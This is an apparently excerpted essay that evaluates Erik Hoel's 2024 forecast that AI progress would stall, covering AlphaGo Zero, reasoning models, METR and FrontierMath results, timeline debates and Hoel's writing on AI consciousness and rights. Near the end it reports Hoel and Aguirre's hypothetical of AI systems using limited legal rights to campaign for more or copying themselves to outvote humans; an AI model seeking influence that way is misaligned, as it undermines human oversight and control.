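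A commenter on Hoel's *The Intrinsic Perspective* objected that AI researchers had never stopped using search. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, combined it with learning. The commenter also cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with more computing power. Hoel answered that the lesson might be only half right, because if search alone were enough, there would have been no "AI winter", the long period when progress nearly stopped. The commenter thought the computers of that time had been too weak.

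AlphaGo is also good evidence against Lighthill's argument. Go has far too many possible games for a program to examine, and AlphaGo succeeded because its networks narrowed its search to the moves worth considering. Another reader asked how anyone solves a problem without searching through all the possible solutions. People must also ignore most possible solutions, so the contrast Hoel drew between search and human thought is less sharp than he suggested.

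### When search trains the network

The comparison with undergraduates leaves out learning. If all 1,000 students studied the best solution any of them found to each problem, they would start the next one as better physicists. After enough rounds, their original ability would be a poor guide to what they could do.

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, in roughly this way. Given a position, its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search used those suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to favour that move without a search, so the next search started from a stronger network and found even better moves. AlphaZero later learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

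DeepMind also measured how well AlphaGo Zero's network played without search. The network began with random play and reached a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete AlphaGo system that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Hoel was right that search can add a great deal of strength, but in this case it also made the network itself far better.

His own example, AlphaProof, works the same way. According to the DeepMind passage he quoted, a "training loop" reinforced successful proofs, even during the contest. Hoel did not discuss what this meant for his claim about a fixed starting point, although in 2023 he had cited game-playing AIs that improve themselves as a reason to worry.

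OpenAI had not published full details of how it made o1, but it had said that it used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Through this training, o1 learned to write a long chain of reasoning, detect mistakes and try another approach when one failed. This is search in a loose sense, since the model explores and backtracks, but it differs from the case Hoel described because the training changed the model itself. Narayanan and colleagues also distinguished models trained to reason from tricks such as ranking many answers from an unchanged model.

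OpenAI's results on AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, help to separate the two effects:

| Model | One attempt per problem | Majority vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1 | 74% | 83% |

Taking 64 attempts added only four points to GPT-4o's score, much as Hoel would have predicted. But o1 solved about eight times as many problems as GPT-4o with a single attempt each, so its advantage didn't come from picking the best of many answers. Some of that gain came from reasoning for longer, so the table doesn't show that o1 was more intelligent in every respect. The second half of OpenAI's chart showed that o1's score also rose with more reinforcement learning. Lovely took this for pre-training, but it was a later stage of training that companies had only begun to scale up.

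Hoel's point about subjects holds up better than his point about search. Training has a reliable signal when a game has a winner or a computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody has an equally good test for an essay. Narayanan and colleagues therefore expected rapid but uneven gains. They recalled that reinforcement learning had caused similar excitement a decade earlier, when it mastered Atari games but then failed to spread much further. They also noticed that reasoning models did badly as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. On their own test of reproducing published research, an agent using o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, scored 24%, while one using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38%. But they thought this looked fairly easy to fix, because as far as they knew nobody had yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools.

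Krishnan was more optimistic. He admitted o1 was not much better at writing but thought it was already useful to experts in many fields. Neither reply established how far the benefits of the new training would extend beyond mathematics and code. Models have since improved much faster than Hoel expected.

### What a stall would mean for the danger

Hoel still did not think a plateau would make AI safe, and he ended the essay by writing that humanity would live with the existential risk of AI forever. But he now thought AGI and superintelligence would arrive later than people had expected, unless there were further fundamental breakthroughs. He said he hoped he was right, for the sake of human culture, children who need to find meaning in their own abilities, and a species that had thought it wise to build something smarter than itself.

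Lovely had a similar thought, based on the cost of test-time compute. If the first AI able to automate AI research needed almost all the available computing power, it could not improve itself very quickly, which might be lucky for humanity.

Hoel's longer timeline depends on both the plateau in pre-training and the claim that the new methods can't make the underlying model smarter. That claim is the weakest part of his case, so his exception for fundamental breakthroughs was a large one. Training models on their own successful reasoning may already have been such a breakthrough when he wrote.

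## Has progress stalled as he predicted, and what has he said since?

AI progress did not stall. Hoel was largely right that making models bigger no longer paid off as it once had, but AI kept improving by other means, and in some fields it passed the level at which he thought it would stop. His November 2024 essay contains six claims that later events can test:

| Hoel's claim | How it stood in December 2026 |
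|---|---|
| AI is levelling off below the level of human experts | Wrong in mathematics and much of programming |
| Test-time compute will matter far less than people expect | Mostly wrong |
| The new gains are limited to certain fields | Partly right |
| OpenAI may never release a GPT-5 | Wrong |
| OpenAI is holding back Sora because it is poor | Partly right about the quality, wrong about the release |
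| AGI will come later than people had expected | Undecided, but the evidence is against him |

### Sora and GPT-5

OpenAI released Sora less than a month after the essay and admitted that its videos often broke the laws of physics, as Hoel had complained. He had expected mostly laughter, but so many people tried to sign up on the first day that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new accounts.

In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion, the model that had reportedly disappointed its staff, as GPT-4.5. The name fit Hoel's claim that models were stuck at a "GPT-4.5ish" level, and the results were fairly good evidence for his view of pre-training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, the model scored 37% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. It cost developers thirty times as much as GPT-4o for the same amount of input, and OpenAI stopped selling it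 to them that July.

The same announcement contains evidence against his view of test-time compute. A small, cheap reasoning model called o3-mini scored 87% on the exam. But on a set of real freelance programming jobs, it completed only 11%, while GPT-4.5 completed 33%. In early 2025 it was still reasonable to think that test-time compute worked best on exam-like problems.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users were disappointed, and Hoel (2025) headed his news roundup that month *GPT-5's debut is slop*. ("Slop" means low-quality material that people generate in bulk with AI.) To measure progress, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR put this "time horizon" at about five minutes for GPT-4 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. That jump is large enough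 to justify the name, but OpenAI had released another strong reasoning model, o3, only four months earlier, and users who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw a much smaller improvement.

### Did AI stop short of human experts?

The time horizon has since grown much longer. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. It estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

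A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and those tasks have checkable answers, unlike the work in many jobs. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for 27 hours. But METR also compared models with skilled people on coding and optimisation, and the models usually matched or beat them. This directly contradicts Hoel, who had expected AI to level off below experts in their own fields.

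Results in mathematics count more strongly against his forecast. The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems, in the same month as Hoel's essay. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, that models had reached 94% by September. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters and had predicted 32% by the end of 2026.

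Hoel would have reason to be suspicious of such a score, since he thought companies were teaching their models to the test. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems. Unsolved problems make a better test because nobody can teach a model answers that no one knows.

### One Einstein or 1,000 undergraduates

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and published a computer-checked version in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room you need to turn a needle around, and human mathematicians did not prove it in three dimensions until 2025.

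When Hoel bet on one Einstein over 1,000 physics undergraduates, he assumed that the model doing the searching would stay about as good as GPT-4. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and nothing reveals a wrong step until the end. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts, too rarely for any amount of computing to help. A model that is right 99% of the time will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. Real systems can check some steps along the way, so the contrast is less extreme. But if Hoel was right that search can't make up for a weak model, the actual proof is good evidence that the models themselves had become much stronger.

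It doesn't show that AI can do everything Einstein did. Mathematicians had already stated the conjecture, and a computer could verify the proof. Einstein had to work out which questions to ask, and his theories needed experiments to confirm them.

Hoel had raised doubts about AI mathematics a month earlier in *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* (2026), published on 9 September. He described a race over the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and a mathematician employed by Anthropic had spent a year on it in their own time, using AI models as tools. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The pair and OpenAI announced separate solutions on the same day. Buckmaster had first heard that OpenAI's solution took very little human input, but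 later learned that a whole team had worked on it.

Hoel concluded that companies might be exaggerating how much their models do alone. His doubt about who deserves the credit is fair, but it does little to support his 2024 forecast. Even if people supplied the main ideas, an AI that can help experts finish such a problem is far more capable than GPT-4.

He also doubted the value of the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao had called some AI proofs "odorless", meaning they lack the insight that usually comes with a human proof. Hoel compared them to a fantasy trilogy written by GPT-6. He thought the model could now write one with consistent characters, a working plot and even a map, but that he probably wouldn't want to read it. He no longer disputed that AI could do such work, but he questioned whether people would get what they wanted from it.

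### What survives of the forecast

Hoel's claim about pre-training has some support from Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 research that made scaling famous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, from 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had driven recent gains more than extra computing power had. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much computing.

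Hoel was therefore right that size alone would not drive progress as it had before. But he had also concluded that networks would stop getting much smarter, and Kaplan's account suggests that developers found ways to make them smarter with the same computing power. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If so, two years of better methods have the same effect as a 36-fold increase in computing power. Scale still matters, however, and Kaplan called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

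It is less clear how much of the progress came from test-time compute. A 2026 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, has a chapter called "Inference scaling wasn't as big as believed". Inference scaling is another name for using more test-time compute. If that is right, Hoel had some reason to think people were expecting too much of longer reasoning. But then most of the improvement must have come from better-trained models, which he had said were no longer arriving.

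His claim that the gains are limited to certain fields has held up better. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster he had quoted in 2024, made a related argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were building practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they couldn't, AGI was not imminent. "Pointless" is too strong, because a company may want useful skills now even if a better learner is coming. But the need for so much separate practice suggests that a model's abilities don't spread to new work as easily as a person's.

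In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This supports Hoel's view that progress would be uneven. But they also called AI transformative and expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, so they do not support his idea of a plateau.

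AI has also improved at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design, and people judge whether a client would find the result at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21%.

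This is the best evidence that the gains have spread beyond mathematics and code, because no program can check whether an animation is good. The best model fell short on nearly six projects in ten, so Hoel can fairly say that AI is still worse than professionals at much of this work, but not that its progress there has levelled off.

### Have timelines grown longer?

Hoel expected AGI to arrive later than people had thought, and for part of 2025 more people agreed with him. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that OpenAI's first reasoning models led many people to expect AGI soon, but scepticism then grew that year. Early in 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI quickly builds better and better AI.

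Researchers still disagree about how soon this might happen. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil that November. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and thought full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after it. Even Erdil's forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had reached its limit in 2024.

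Patel shares several of Hoel's doubts but doesn't expect a long wait for superintelligence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still argued that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Patel also thought it naive to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work, but expected superintelligence by 2030 because AI might speed up the research needed to fix such weaknesses.

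There is some evidence that this has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) urged caution because Anthropic had commissioned the study and, shortly before selling shares to the public, removed what METR considered the most useful evidence from the published version. METR also called its estimate very uncertain. The 80% figure is less reliable than the finding that progress continued, which many other results support.

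### Has he revised his view?

Hoel published a retraction of his no free lunch argument, but he doesn't seem to have published either a retraction or a new defence of his 2024 forecast. He has accepted that AI keeps improving. In *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (12 November 2026), he wrote, "AI capabilities keep increasing—spikily, yes, but they are." He still keeps part of his old claim, since "spikily" means that AI is improving much more at some things than at others.

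Hoel had been responding to the new results for some months. On 23 May 2026 he published *But Dumbo could already fly?*, about OpenAI's solutions to problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the subtitle he calls it "100% pure human copium", slang for a comforting story people tell themselves after a defeat. On 15 September he published *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, which calls for a ban on machines that make smarter machines. Five days earlier, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) had described a surge of public alarm, set off by an Anthropic researcher who resigned over fears about safety. A ban would have seemed much less urgent to Hoel in late 2024.

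### Slop, passion and children

Many of the harms that concern Hoel don't require superintelligence. In 2024 he hoped that a stall would spare human culture from "unconscious AI slop". But models can fill the internet with mediocre writing without surpassing experts, so a stall would have given culture only limited protection.

He made the case about creative work in *A green screen for thought itself*, an essay written after Twitter became X in July 2023. He took up a remark by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that the world is "a museum of passion projects". Hoel thought good books and films exist because somebody cared enough to struggle through making them, and that AI would weaken this drive by making the work too easy. He contrasted Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings* with the later *Hobbit* films, which relied on computer graphics.

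The example is less clear than he suggests, because the earlier films also relied on computer graphics, for Gollum and for their huge battles. The director used the technology well in those films and less well in the later ones. It is still plausible that a writer who can get an acceptable paragraph in seconds will less often keep working until it is good.

By September 2026 he worried that AI would also make people hide their work. The title *Culture Becomes a Dark Forest* comes from a novel by Liu Cixin in which every civilisation in the universe stays silent because others destroy any that reveal themselves. Buckmaster and his colleague had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained a model on those sessions and got no answer. Hoel saw a similar danger for writers and scientists, who could lose a discovery by sharing it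 too early.

An unanswered question doesn't prove that OpenAI used the drafts. But even the fear that it did could make researchers more secretive, and mathematics depends on people building on each other's unfinished ideas, as Buckmaster built on the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Readers liked this essay more than any other that Hoel published between April and mid-November 2026.

Hoel has also written a good deal about children's education. In 2025 he published a series on teaching very young children to read, including *How I taught my 3-year-old to read like a 9-year-old* (28 May) and *Literacy lag* (31 July). On 1 October 2026 he brought AI into the subject with *How do I tell my kids about AI?*, whose subtitle proposes that education should "recapitulate civilization", that is, take children through what humanity has learned.

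An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), gives some support to the worry about children. Nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics, some with a chatbot based on GPT-4. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers did 127% better on practice problems than those without a chatbot, and about as well in the exam. The harm seems to come from letting the AI do the thinking, so schools may be able to avoid much of it.

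### Chatbots and consciousness

In August 2025 Anthropic let some of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models had experiences that mattered. Hoel opposed such "exit rights" on 24 September in *Against Treating Chatbots as Conscious*. In 2023 he had been willing to use people's concern for Sydney as a reason to slow AI down, but he now thought it a mistake to act on such concern.

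He made a formal argument against LLM consciousness that December in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*. A scientific theory of consciousness should make predictions that could turn out false, and it should look at more than what a system says. An LLM's weights stay fixed while people use it, so in principle you could replace it with a much simpler system that gives the same answers, such as an enormous lookup table that stores a reply to every possible input. Hoel argued that no theory meeting both requirements could count such a replacement as conscious, and that LLMs are too close to these systems for such a theory to count them as conscious either. He said people are different because they keep learning from each experience, so a fixed table can't stand in for them.

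The argument depends on accepting his rules for a good theory, and it wouldn't cover an AI that kept learning after its release. He returned to the subject several times in 2026, publishing *We consciousness researchers have failed you* on 29 April and *Don't dethrone consciousness!* on 5 June. In the subtitle of the second, he calls it culturally dangerous to think that LLMs are conscious. By November he was less confident that arguments could settle the matter. He wrote that new studies and changes in how AI works had strengthened the case for AI consciousness over the past year, though he didn't say that ChatGPT was conscious.

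He therefore proposed "qualiaphobic" AI, which engineers would design not to be conscious. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what it is like to see red.) One approach is to remove or change the features that popular theories associate with consciousness. Another is to make AI more like a lookup table, and a third is to break up any experience it might have. He argued that engineers wouldn't need to know which theory is true, as long as the finished system wouldn't be conscious under any of them.

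This may be hard to achieve. Someone who thinks that behaving like a conscious being is enough to be conscious won't care how engineers rearranged the inside. A real lookup table is also impossible to build. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hoel only wants to move AI closer to a lookup table, but if this makes AI less capable, companies will have little reason to do it.

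He also hoped that an AI with good reason to believe it wasn't conscious would know that its selfish goals couldn't matter. But a chess program plays to win without believing that winning matters. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his 2022 essay, in which he wanted to prevent intelligent machines without consciousness. He now wants to build such machines so that humans remain the only beings whose interests count.

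On 2 December 2026 he extended the argument to law in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, which introduces a paper he wrote with Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute. They argue that even if current AIs have some form of consciousness, it isn't the kind that justifies giving them the legal rights humans have. They also oppose giving AI the more limited personhood that companies have, because an AI could use a few rights to campaign for more. If AIs could vote, somebody could copy one until the copies outvoted all humans. Hoel was especially worried about proposals in Delaware to allow companies run by AI, since companies can already own property and spend money to influence elections.

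One reader replied that the law had already given too many rights to companies and other organisations, which could now use AI to argue for more. If so, denying AI personhood would leave much of the problem unsolved, because a company's human directors could still let an AI make all its decisions.
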